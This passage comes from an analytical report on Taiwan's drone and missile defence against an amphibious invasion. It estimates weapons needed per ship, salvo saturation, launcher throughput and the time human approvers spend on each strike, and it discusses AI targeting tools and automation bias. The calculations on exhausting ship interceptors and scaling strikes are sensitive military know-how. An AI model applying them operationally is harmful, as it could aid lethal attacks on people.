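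Bad weather could help some of the defender's weapons. *The Black Sea Blueprint for Taiwan*, by Semenchenko, Carpenter and colleagues, draws on interviews with Ukrainian drone-boat operators for the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research centre. It argues that the strait's rough water is an advantage because heavy seas and poor visibility hide a drone boat's wake, which high-altitude surveillance can detect from dozens of kilometres away on a smooth sea. Storms, and in some cases darkness, may be among the few conditions in which a boat can get near a valuable ship without being detected early.

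Rough seas plausibly make drone boats harder to detect, but the PLA chooses the day. If its landing craft need waves below 2 m, the first crossing will come in calm weather, when drone boats are easier to spot. Night is more useful to the defence because it comes every day, whatever the sea state. Rough weather could matter more later, when ships have to bring supplies across without waiting for a good forecast. Semenchenko and colleagues also see the supply runs as a good time to attack, because even minor attacks could delay ships that have only a short time to unload.

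Small aerial drones have the opposite problem. It is reasonable to assume that a small camera quadcopter can cope with winds of 10 to 12 metres per second. But a quadcopter that cruises at 15 metres per second would advance at only 3 metres per second against a 12-metre-per-second wind. It would need 28 minutes to fly 5 km, longer than the landing craft need to reach the beach. An FPV drone flying at 150 km/h would take under three minutes against the same wind. Strengthening wind would therefore stop the slow bombers and surveillance drones well before the fast attack drones. The effect of rain is harder to quantify, but it blurs the camera picture that both the pilot and a pixel-lock drone rely on.

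Still, wind that grounds the quadcopters would probably also keep the landing craft in their ships.

Cloud can be thick even when the sea is calm. The Diplomat's *Clouds Over China* (2025) reports some cloud over the strait 50 to 80% of the time, which makes it hard to watch the areas across the water. Ordinary cameras on satellites, or on the high-altitude balloons that Pettyjohn and Campbell propose, could miss the fleet during the three hours before it reaches the outer layer. An approver would then have less time to prepare.

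### Time available in each layer

The distances below are published figures or follow from them. The times are calculated at two speeds, Pettyjohn and Campbell's 15 knots and an assumed 10 knots for a slow convoy. The unloading time is also an assumption.

| Stretch | Distance | Time at 15 knots | Time at 10 knots | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's coast to the outer layer | 90 km | 3.2 hours | 4.9 hours | Cloud may hide the fleet for part of this |
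| Outer layer | 40 km | 1.4 hours | 2.2 hours | The fleet may wait here for hours |
| Middle layer | 35 km | 1.3 hours | 1.9 hours | Big ships halt to launch; mines slow the landing craft |
| Last 5 km | 5 km | 11 minutes | 16 minutes | 2.7 minutes for a hovercraft at 60 knots; about 4 minutes of warning if visibility is 2 km |
| The beach | None | 15 minutes to unload (assumed) | 15 minutes to unload (assumed) | Wrecks, mines and the tide |

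## How many weapons it takes to stop one ship

The defenders have a few hours to attack the fleet in the outer and middle layers, and about ten minutes to attack each wave of landing craft. The number of engagements they must fit into that time depends on how many weapons it takes to stop one vessel.

Few published sources put a number on this. Pettyjohn and Campbell do, in an endnote to the CNAS report, for their raid of 100 attack drones and 50 cruise missiles. The drones resemble the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136. The missiles are American Harpoons, flying without GPS or any updates after launch. The method comes from RAND's 2009 study, and it multiplies the number of weapons by four chances:

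*Ships damaged = weapons fired × chance a weapon works × chance it gets past the defences and hits × chance the ship has not already been hit × chance the hit disables or sinks the ship*

The table shows the calculation for both groups of weapons. The chances in brackets are Pettyjohn and Campbell's, and the other numbers follow from them.

| | 100 drones | 50 Harpoons |
|---|---|---|
| Work properly | 50 (0.5) | 45 (0.9) |
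| Get past the defences and hit | 25 (0.5) | 22.5 (0.5) |
| Hit a ship that has not already been hit | 12.5 (0.5) | 11.3 (0.5) |
| Disable or sink it | 2.5 (0.2) | 7.9 (0.7) |
| **Weapons fired per ship damaged** | **40** | **6.3** |

The whole raid damages about ten ships, at roughly 14 weapons each.

These chances are judgements, not measurements, and some are easy to question. The drone and the missile have the same even chance of getting past the defences and hitting, which seems too high for the drone. A Geran flies at about 180 km/h, so a ship's guns can fire at it for about a minute, while a Harpoon is nearly five times as fast.

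In another respect, the calculation underestimates the drones' effectiveness. It treats a second hit on the same ship as wasted, even though the first hit fails to disable the ship four times out of five. Suppose the 25 drones that hit landed two to a ship, on 12.5 ships. Each ship would have a 36% chance of being disabled, for an expected total of 4.5 disabled ships instead of 2.5, and the number of drones needed to disable one ship would fall from 40 to 22.

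### Changing one number at a time

The formula multiplies the four chances together, so halving any one of them doubles the number of weapons needed. The table below changes one chance at a time and keeps Pettyjohn and Campbell's values for the other three. The alternative values are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range.

| Chance that is changed | Drones per ship: worse case | Drones per ship: better case | Harpoons per ship: worse case | Harpoons per ship: better case |
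|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon works | 67 (0.3) | 22 (0.9) | 9.5 (0.6) | 6.0 (0.95) |
| Gets past the defences and hits | 200 (0.1) | 25 (0.8) | 32 (0.1) | 4.0 (0.8) |
| Ship has not already been hit | 80 (0.25) | 22 (0.9) | 12.7 (0.25) | 3.5 (0.9) |
| Hit disables the ship | 80 (0.1) | 16 (0.5) | 11.1 (0.4) | 4.9 (0.9) |

Small errors also compound. If each of the four probabilities for the drone were a fifth lower than assumed, it would take 98 drones to stop a ship instead of 40.

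The third row is the most relevant to approval, because a person could improve that chance by choosing targets. In the outer layer the drones attack any ship they find, so several may go for the same one, probably whichever looks biggest on radar. If an officer could give every weapon a different ship, the chance could rise from 0.5 to nearly 1, and the number of drones per ship would fall from 40 towards 20. This would take more decisions, but it could save up to half the weapons.

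### Defences that fill up and run out

The formula gives the hundredth drone the same chance as the first, which is unrealistic because a warship can shoot at only a limited number of targets at once and can run out of interceptors, the missiles it fires at incoming weapons. A raid may therefore overwhelm a ship that would have stopped a slightly smaller one completely.

Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, described this with what are now known as the salvo equations. In its simplest form, the result of one raid is:

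*Ships put out of action = (well-aimed weapons arriving − weapons the defences stop) ÷ hits needed per ship*

Suppose each of ten ships can stop four weapons per raid, and two hits put a ship out of action. These numbers are illustrative.

| Weapons arriving together | Stopped | Hits | Ships put out of action | Weapons per ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | No ship stopped |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
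| 60 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 6 |

The last 20 of the 60 weapons do all the damage. If the 60 arrived as two separate raids of 30, the ships would stop them all.

Earlier raids can still help by using up interceptors. If each of the ten ships carries 24 interceptors and fires two at every weapon it stops, three raids of 40 weapons score no hits but use up all the interceptors. A fourth raid of 40 then scores 40 hits, twice the 20 needed to put all ten ships out of action. The four raids use 16 weapons per ship, but the first 120 weapons could be cheap decoys.

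Pettyjohn and Campbell count on both effects. They expect crews facing a mixed raid to have too little time to tell decoys from missiles, so the ships must fire at everything. Their estimate of ten ships simply adds the drones' result to the missiles' result, so it leaves out this benefit and may be too low in that respect. If the drones drew enough fire to raise the Harpoons' chance of getting through from 0.5 to 0.7, the missiles alone would damage 11 ships instead of eight.

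One weakness of the salvo equations is that they assume ships share the work of defence perfectly and hits are spread evenly among them. The equations also work best for defences that run out, and guns and jammers last much longer than missiles. Ukraine shoots down Gerans with small interceptor drones such as the Surveyor, which Pettyjohn and Campbell credit with thousands of kills at US$15,000 each. China could put similar drones on its ships, and exhausting the defence would then take far more attackers.

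Even so, the defence could not easily space out its attacks to give a person time to approve each one, because the ships would then have time to defend against each one.

### What Ukraine's attacks suggest

Ukraine's drone boat attacks on Russian warships are the nearest thing to a test at sea, and their results vary widely. Russia counted seven boats in the October 2022 attack on Sevastopol harbour and admitted minor damage to one minesweeper. In August 2023 a single boat crippled the landing ship Olenegorsky Gornyak near Novorossiysk. The missile corvette Ivanovets sank in February 2024 after an attack by about ten boats, of which around six hit, according to Ukrainian accounts.

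That is between one and ten boats per ship hit. The true average is probably higher, because Ukraine has little reason to publicise attacks in which Russia destroyed every boat. These ships were also in or near harbour or lightly protected, and lacked the escorts an invasion fleet would have.

Semenchenko and colleagues tell Taiwan to expect heavier losses, because they think the PLA could destroy more than half of a wave of drone boats before it reached its targets. If we assume that 60% are lost and that stopping a ship takes two hits, Taiwan would need five boats per ship. Pettyjohn and Campbell want each boat to carry at least 180 kg of explosive and hit at the waterline, where it could sink even a large warship. The attack drones they describe carry 50 to 100 kg and would be unlikely to sink a ship that size.

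For the small drones used near the beach, the best evidence comes from the land war in Ukraine. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute reported in early 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported around the same time that strikes by ordinary drones succeeded 10 to 20% of the time, compared with 70 to 80% when the drone steered itself over the last stretch. Self-steering cut the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two.

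A landing craft is larger than most of those targets and might take three hits to stop, though this is another assumption. Three hits take 20 drones at a 15% success rate and four at 75%. Pettyjohn and Campbell propose salvos of 15 to 20 drones against the landing craft in the middle layer, which is close to the 20 needed at the lower success rate, but they don't specify how many craft one salvo should stop.

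Machine guidance could therefore cut the number of engagements near the beach by a factor of five. With pixel lock, the pilot would still choose the target.

These rates may not hold at sea. Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that the more advanced guidance systems orient the drone by terrain, which open water lacks. Developers would probably have to train the software on artificial images. The rates also come from a war in which crews had years to practise. Roy (2026), in *How useful are the Ukraine and Iran wars to Taiwan’s defence strategy?*, argues more broadly that the lessons of those wars may be difficult to adapt to Taiwan's conditions.

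### Swarms in American wargames

RAND and the US Air Force have simulated large numbers of drones over the strait, with encouraging results. In TWZ's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames*, the RAND researcher David Ochmanek describes 1,000 uncrewed aircraft that fly just below the speed of sound and each look like an F-35 fighter on radar. They spread out ahead of the American aircraft and find the Chinese ships, whose crews must either use up their missiles on the drones or let the drones locate them.

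In a 2020 Air Force wargame, a similar swarm helped defeat the invasion, though later reporting called the victory "pyrrhic" because of the American losses. Most of the drones served as sensors, and a few carried weapons that could hit small ships.

These games are evidence that drones are useful as scouts and bait. They provide little evidence of how many drones it takes to stop a ship, because crewed American aircraft did much of the striking, and the CNAS plan does not use them. TWZ also reports no figure for weapons per ship.

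Ochmanek suggests how a swarm could bring that figure down. The drones would share what they detected and assign each incoming weapon a ship and a point on its hull. Each weapon would then be more likely to hit a ship that had not already been hit, and to disable it. But the swarm would be choosing the targets. When a wargame official asked who would command hundreds of aircraft, Ochmanek compared the job to dispatching Uber drivers in Manhattan, which is done by software rather than by "Mildred sitting at a switchboard". He also thought it impractical for people to fly hundreds or thousands of drones remotely.

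### Weapons for the whole fleet

These figures and the earlier target counts give a rough number of engagements for the first crossing. The table assumes that the defence has to stop half the targets. It applies the mixed-raid figure of 14.5 weapons per ship to everything except landing craft and infantry boats, which probably overstates the number needed to stop the militia boats. Small infantry boats need one hit each, and the ranges reflect FPV drone success rates from 75% down to 15%.

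| | Low | Middle | High | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships to stop | 20 | 90 | 145 | Calculated: half of the earlier counts |
| Weapons against ships | 290 | 1,300 | 2,100 | Calculated from the CNAS raid |
| Landing craft to stop | 0 | 60 | 60 | Calculated: half of the earlier counts |
| FPV drones against landing craft | 0 | 240 to 1,200 | 240 to 1,200 | Calculated; three hits each assumed |
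| Infantry boats to stop | 0 | 0 | 400 | Calculated: half of the earlier count |
| FPV drones against infantry boats | 0 | 0 | 530 to 2,700 | Calculated; one hit each assumed |
| **Engagements** | **290** | **1,500 to 2,500** | **2,900 to 6,000** | Calculated |

Without cruise missiles, the totals are much higher. At 40 drones per ship, stopping the 90 ships in the middle case takes 3,600 drones instead of 1,300 mixed weapons.

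Even these totals are small compared with Taiwan's goal of about 200,000 drones. However, most of those drones are not yet on order, and many are too small to reach a ship 60 km away.

### What Taiwan could fire

Taiwan's supply of weapons limits the number of engagements it can carry out, and therefore the number of approvals. The table compares published purchases and plans with the weapons-per-ship figures above. The Harpoon figure comes from the Modern War Institute and the others from Kessler.

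| Weapon | Number | Status | Ships it could stop (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpoon cruise missiles | 400 | Bought | 63, at 6.3 per ship |
| Chien Hsiang attack drones | About 300 | Production goals for two versions | 7, at 40 per ship |
| Altius-700M attack drones | 1,554 | Funded in May 2026 | 39, at 40 per ship |
| Drone boats | 1,500 | Planned | 300, at 5 per ship |

The first three rows add up to 109 ships, more than the 90 in the middle case. That is a surprisingly good result for Taiwan, but it assumes that every weapon arrives from the factory, survives the bombardment and is launched in time. It also assumes that an Altius is as likely to disable a ship as a Geran, which has a much bigger warhead. But the total leaves out Taiwan's own Hsiung Feng anti-ship missiles.

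The drone boats look like the best buy by far, but they may not reach the fleet in time. Taiwan's navy requires them to have a range of only 44 km, according to Kessler, while the outer layer begins 80 km from shore. Pettyjohn and Campbell want a range of 750 km, so that boats could also set out from the east coast and attack from several sides.

The missiles will probably run out first. Each CNAS raid uses 50 Harpoons, so 400 would be enough for eight raids and would stop about 83 ships. After that, Taiwan would have to use its own missiles or fall back on drones that are a sixth as effective. Taiwan's state weapons developer plans to build the American Barracuda-500, a cruise missile designed to be much cheaper. If it performed as well as a Harpoon, buying it would reduce the number of engagements more than buying extra drones would.

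Taiwan would fight the first crossing with whatever it had already stored. Its factories could not make up a shortfall during the battle. Pettyjohn and Campbell put Taiwan's output at 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, against a goal of 180,000 a year by 2028. Ukraine builds about 200,000 a month, which would take Taiwan 20 years at 10,000 a year. In a month of war, Taiwan would add about 830, assuming nobody bombed the factories. Semenchenko and colleagues think almost nothing could reach the island from abroad for at least the first 30 days.

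The PLA would try to destroy those stores before its ships sailed. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that the PLA could fly at least 100 fighter sorties every two hours to look for launchers. They believe mobile air defences could keep the aircraft from lingering over the island, which would make small launchers hard to find. Semenchenko and colleagues call for a large network of protected storage sites. They also warn that launching enough boats to overwhelm the fleet takes time, during which the PLA would be watching and shooting.

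The number of launchers sets another limit:

*Weapons launched per hour = launchers × weapons per launcher ÷ hours to move and reload*

A Chien Hsiang truck holds 12 drones, so a raid of 100 takes nine trucks. Stopping the 90 ships in the middle case takes about 870 drones as well as the missiles. At 15 knots, the fleet crosses the outer and middle layers in 2.7 hours. Assuming a truck needs three hours to move and reload, each can fire only once during the crossing, so Taiwan needs 73 trucks. If the fleet waits six hours in the outer layer, each truck can fire three times and 25 are enough. If the bombardment destroys a third of the trucks beforehand, those numbers rise to 110 and 37.

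For the long-range drones, the shortage of launchers could limit the rate of engagements before the shortage of approvers does. This is less likely near the beach, where a soldier can launch an FPV drone by hand.

### Whether Taiwan can build it

Wes Hutto doubts that Taiwan will ever have these weapons in large numbers. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, he calls the plan "creative and brilliant" as an operation but thinks Taiwan's politics and military culture will prevent it. He argues that fighters and submarines also show that Taiwan is a state like any other, so the armed forces will be reluctant to give them up for drones. He cites survey research in which people who trusted the military were more willing to fight, and worries that rebuilding the force around drones could weaken that trust. Voters are also divided over whether China is a threat, and he doubts they would accept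 turning the island into an armed camp. Instead, he wants the United States to commit clearly to defending Taiwan.

The drone act that the opposition passed in August weakens part of this argument. Kessler finds that opposition leaders object mainly to the cost and lack of oversight, not to drones themselves. Even so, he thinks a fully Taiwanese drone arsenal is possible within a decade but probably not within the next few years, when some analysts think the danger will be greatest.

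Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that the drones would help much even if Taiwan had them. At an event covered in Focus Taiwan's *Drones unlikely to offer Taiwan asymmetric edge over China* (2026), he argued that drones do not inherently favour the weaker side, because China can build and use them too. At the same event, Timothy Walton of the Hudson Institute advised Taiwan to stop focusing on quantity and buy systems that solve particular problems. Yau Hon-min of Taiwan's National Defense University said Taiwan must be able to repair and replace its drones once the war has begun.

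Hanacek and Richards's *The Arsenal of Autonomy*, published a month earlier, offers a reply to Roggeveen, arguing that the width of the strait favours the defender. To carry a 10-pound (4.5 kg) payload across it, China would generally need a petrol-driven drone weighing several hundred pounds, which would have to search for hidden targets. Taiwan could carry the same payload on a light battery-powered drone, launched from a hiding place near the beach against craft in the open. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, agree that drones can strengthen the defence, but only if Taiwan can build them cheaply, keep building them under attack and deal with Chinese countermeasures.

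The argument about distance is convincing for the last few kilometres, where small drones can reach the landing craft. It is weaker further out, where Taiwan also needs bigger drones and China can launch interceptors from the ships under attack. If those interceptors and the ships' other defences cut a drone's chance of hitting a ship from 0.5 to 0.1, stopping 90 ships with drones alone would take 18,000 drones instead of 3,600.

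## How long a human approval takes

The time an approval takes can be measured in two ways. Elapsed time runs from when a sensor detects a ship until the order to attack it goes out, and much of it may be spent waiting for a message, a second opinion or an officer who is busy with another ship. It affects whether the weapon will find the ship, since a ship at 15 knots moves about 460 m every minute. Attention time is the time the approver spends on that ship, and it limits how many ships one approver can review. Most published claims about faster targeting concern elapsed time.

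### From a contact to an order

When a contact appears 30 km off the coast, in the middle layer, a person or some software first has to notice it. The approver then has to work out whether it is a landing ship, a requisitioned ferry or a fishing boat carrying a reflector. The next step is to check that the weapon won't hit a neutral ship or one of Taiwan's own drone boats instead. The approver must also compare the target with the rules in force, which might allow attacks on any warship but on merchant ships only if they are carrying troops. The approver then decides, and the order goes to a particular launcher.

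The US military's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, covers most of this route. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that computer-vision models find and label objects in satellite images and drone video, and that people check the labels. The software then uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or launchers that could attack, and the user can order the strike from the same screen. A Pentagon official said the job used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

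| Step | What software has shortened | What the approver still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| See the object | Marks possible targets in images and video | Very little, if the software works in these conditions |
| Identify it | Suggests a label | Confirm or reject the label |
| Check for neutral ships and friendly forces | Shows known friendly forces and protected places | Look for anything missing from the map |
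| Match it to the rules | Passes the request to the people who must agree | Judge whether the rules allow the attack |
| Decide | Suggests priorities and weapons | Take the decision |
| Send the order | Fills in the details and transmits it | Click |

The third row is harder at sea than on land. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* describes a Maven map that outlines friendly forces, schools and hospitals in blue. Someone can mark a hospital once because it stays where it is, but a neutral ship moves, and if its crew has switched off its transponder, nothing on the map will show that it is neutral.

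Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote the 2026 book *Project Maven* about the programme that produced the software. She said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that people had originally taken part at six points in the decision process. With Maven, computers were replacing them at three of those points, and at a fourth a person only supervised. Her reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024. The commander still made the final decision to strike.

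Software is most likely to perform poorly over the Taiwan Strait at the identification step. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms trained in deserts fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was green. They also failed in Ukraine's snow, and could not recognise tanks that had lost their turrets. Retraining improved accuracy but took time, which Taiwan would not have on the first day. A similar failure at sea could lead an approver to send more drones at a transport that is already disabled.

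The Pentagon began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale in 2023 and has since shown its most senior general software that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson said the accuracy was still lower than anyone would want. On a boat with one camera, a drop of spray can interrupt tracking.

If the labels are often wrong, the approver has to identify each ship personally. The software would still save search time, but it would add false alarms, which also take attention to reject.

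### What the American exercises demonstrated

Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, provides the best evidence of how much time software can save. In the first exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in satellite images and a Marine missile unit hit it. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that passing the target from the algorithm to the missile unit took 743 minutes. By August 2024, this step took less than a minute.

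That is a large improvement for a defence against ships, because a ship at 15 knots could cross the strait twice in 743 minutes. The exercise shows that software can remove nearly all the delay in passing a target from one unit to another. It provides little evidence on how long the decision to strike takes, because those 12 hours were not spent deciding whether to hit the tank.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Iraq cell is reputed to be the most efficient in American history. Probasco left out operational details because the military still uses the system, so the comparison doesn't include targets per hour or an error rate.

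Most of the saving probably came from collecting information. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software had done all the collecting and nothing else had changed, the work would still have needed 60 of the 2,000 people. To get down to 20, people would also have had to analyse the data three times as fast or do less analysis. Cukor's percentages were surely a rough guess, so these numbers are only indicative.

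The figure of 1,000 decisions an hour comes from the same exercises, but it is a goal. Probasco writes that army leaders hope to make a thousand good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them. At that rate, 20 people sharing the work equally would each have 72 seconds per decision, while one commander handling every decision would have 3.6 seconds.

The figures from real operations are much lower. In 2022 the same corps used Maven to pass the locations of possible Russian targets to Ukraine. It shared 70 on some days and 267 on its best day, or about 11 an hour (Kraus 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*). These were only suggestions, and the Ukrainians decided whether to fire.

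### A thousand targets in a day

Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That matches the standard Admiral Aquilino had set for the Pacific, but it may not prove that people can approve strikes as fast as a Hellscape needs.

AI helped with the targeting. Manson reported that the military used Maven's computer vision and Claude, a large language model from Anthropic. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she said that the language model did not find the targets but sped up the process that leads to a decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that people made every final decision and that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the systems.

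His statement doesn't cover what an approver looked at, or for how long. Manson told Hendrix that outsiders could judge the decisions only if the military disclosed how long it spent on each one and how many sources it used to check the target. She also said the thousand targets were not necessarily the result of AI.

CSIS is more confident, and calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before Maven. This makes more sense as a claim about how quickly a staff can prepare new targets. It is hard to accept as a claim about strikes, because the coalition invading Iraq launched about 500 cruise missiles on 21 March 2003 with none of this software.

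The tenfold figure also appears in a widely repeated claim about Maven's capacity. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that the system went from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included language models. In Manson's book, an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which helped run the programme, credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. Starting from 100 targets a day, those gains give 1,000 and then 5,000. The 5,000 figure therefore seems to depend on one anonymous official from an agency with an interest in the programme's success.

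It also measures the number of targets the system can process, rather than the number people can approve or forces can hit. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, the campaign had struck more than 13,000 targets by 9 April. Excluding the first day, the average was about 300 a day, or 12 or 13 an hour.

### Fixed targets and moving ships

The pace of the first day in Iran is a poor guide to the strait because much of the approval work could have been done before the war. A bunker or a radar site stays in one place, so analysts can study it for weeks and a lawyer can review the strike. The approval is still valid days later if nothing around the site has changed. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) puts the normal American lead time for planning a day's air operations at 72 hours.

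If one officer spent 15 minutes on each of 1,000 fixed targets, the work would take 250 hours, or about a month at eight hours a day. All 1,000 strikes could then take place on the same day without anyone having to rush an approval.

Manson expected that many other targets in Iran were moving or had not been on a list beforehand, but the published totals don't separate them from the fixed ones. The number of fast decisions made on those targets would be much better evidence for Taiwan than the 1,000.

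Taiwan could still do some of the work of approving strikes on ships before a war. Analysts can study photographs and radar images of each of the PLA's few dozen large amphibious ships, and commanders can determine that the rules allow attacks on all of them. Once the fleet sails, the approver would only have to confirm that the contact is one of those ships and that nothing else is too close to it.

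Civilian ships are harder to judge. A ferry may carry passengers one week and troops the next, so the approver cannot tell whether it is a lawful target just by recognising it. The approver also needs recent evidence of what the ship is doing, such as sailing in formation with warships or heading for a landing beach, and that evidence quickly goes out of date. After a ten-minute gap in tracking, a ship travelling at 15 knots could be anywhere within 4.6 km of its last known position, possibly among other ships of the same size.

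### Twenty seconds

The most specific report of a fast approval comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that marked tens of thousands of men as suspected militants. One officer reported approving dozens of targets a day and spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the system was known to be wrong in about 10% of cases.

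The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described its systems as tools for analysts, who had to check independently that each target met the definitions in international law and the military's own restrictions.

The two accounts conflict over what the software did. They conflict less over the 20 seconds, because the military described what its rules required and the officer described what happened in practice. The figure still depends on anonymous testimony. It is good evidence that a person can carry out the steps of an approval in 20 seconds, though it provides no evidence that the approval was sound. Checking that a target is male would catch very few of the errors in a list made up almost entirely of men.

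Manson found something similar among American soldiers using Maven. GZERO Media reports that an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each target. Manson worries that people are losing the ability to cross-check. CSIS, by contrast, says Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. Both could be right about different users. Analysts who no longer have to collect data could spend the time saved on checking, but those under pressure for more targets might use it to approve more of them.

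### How good fast approvals are

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong, suggest that Manson is right to worry. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) tested this bias with simulated decisions to kill. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial pictures, each labelled enemy or civilian, and then had to recall the label of one of them. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their choice at random. When it disagreed, they usually changed their minds. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the robot's advice to about 50% after it.

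The participants were not trained officers, and the advice they received was deliberately worthless. Real targeting software would be right more often, so an approver who followed it would often be right too. The experiment is strongest as evidence that a person confirming the computer's choice is not an independent check.

Choosing operators who know something about AI may not stop them from trusting it too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of a person or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A conscript who has taken a short course on the targeting software might therefore be among the most likely to trust it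 too much.

The best recent evidence on time pressure comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure* (2025), Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct answer. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them more severe.

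More time does not remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model. That is more than 12 minutes per case, far longer than anyone would have to decide on a strike against a landing craft. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice on three of the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

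These results are about doctors, and some medical errors are much harder to see than the difference between a hovercraft and a trawler. But they suggest that how approvers use their time matters at least as much as having it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that people relied less on bad advice when the design made them think before accepting it, for example by giving their own answer first. Participants disliked the designs that worked best. Drone software could likewise require the approver to name the ship before it shows its own label, which would add some seconds to every contact.

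Neutral ships would also be easy to miss because they would be rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. In the middle case, 20 of the 440 objects are neutral ships, or about one in 22. An approver who has just correctly accepted 20 targets in a row is badly prepared to notice that the next one is a neutral ship.

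Tiredness would add to this. In Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1948, people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported when it made a double jump. After half an hour, they were missing noticeably more jumps. An approver in the strait would have more to do than Mackworth's volunteers, which should reduce boredom, but the crossing alone takes at least six hours and might begin after days of bombardment.

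### A range to calculate with

None of these sources gives a time for approving an attack on a ship, so any figure for the strait is partly an assumption. The table gives a figure for each step. In a nominal approval, the approver accepts the software's label after a glance, while in a considered approval, the approver looks at the evidence and could realistically say no. The times in the nominal column were chosen to add up to the 20 seconds reported from Gaza.

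| Step | Nominal approval (assumed) | Considered approval (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| See the object | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Identify it | 8 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Check for neutral ships and friendly forces | 3 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Match it to the rules | 0 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Decide | 3 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Send the order | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |
| **Total (calculated)** | **20 seconds** | **2 minutes** |
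| **Plausible range (assumed)** | **5 to 30 seconds** | **1 to 5 minutes** |

The lower end of the nominal range is roughly the time it takes to look at a picture and click. The upper end of the considered range allows time for another look from a drone or a quick call to a second officer. All these times cover only the approver's attention and assume the picture is already on the screen. Elapsed time will be longer if the approver has to wait for the picture.

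A fast approval can still be careful. A soldier on the beach who sees a landing craft full of marines heading straight in can identify it, rule out a neutral ship and apply the rules almost at once. An operator could spend the full five minutes on a ferry 30 km out, seen only on radar among other ferries, and still be unable to identify it.

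## How many approvals an hour, and how many people to give them

The earlier estimates of ships, weapons and time can now go into the formula for the approval rate:

*Approvals per hour = targets to stop × weapons per target ÷ weapons covered by one approval ÷ hours available*

The two examples below apply this to an attack on big ships in the outer layer and to a single wave of landing craft near a beach. They use these inputs:

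| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ships to disable in the outer layer | 100 | Assumed; slightly more than the 90 in the middle case |
| Time in the outer layer | 1.4 hours | Calculated at 15 knots |
| Weapons per ship disabled | 40 drones, or 14.5 in a mixed raid | Calculated from the CNAS raid |
| Ships disabled by one mixed raid | About 10 | Published |
| Landing craft in one wave | 20 | Published |
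| Weapons per landing craft | 10 | Assumed; the earlier range was 4 to 20 |
| Time in the last 5 km | 10 minutes | Rounded from 10.8 minutes at 15 knots |
| Time per approval, outer layer | 20 seconds (nominal) or 2 minutes (considered) | Assumed |
| Time per approval, near the beach | 30 seconds | Assumed |

### A hundred ships in the outer layer

Disabling 100 ships takes 4,000 weapons if Taiwan uses drones alone, and 1,450 if it mixes them with cruise missiles. The table shows approvals per hour for each unit of approval. The six-hour column is for a fleet that waits in the outer layer, and the 24-hour column is for an attack spread over a day.

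| What one approval covers | Total approvals | Per hour over 1.4 hours | Per hour over 6 hours | Per hour over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weapon, drones alone | 4,000 | 2,800 | 670 | 170 |
| One weapon, mixed raids | 1,450 | 1,000 | 240 | 60 |
| One ship | 100 | 70 | 17 | 4 |
| One raid | 10 | 7 | 2 | Under 1 |
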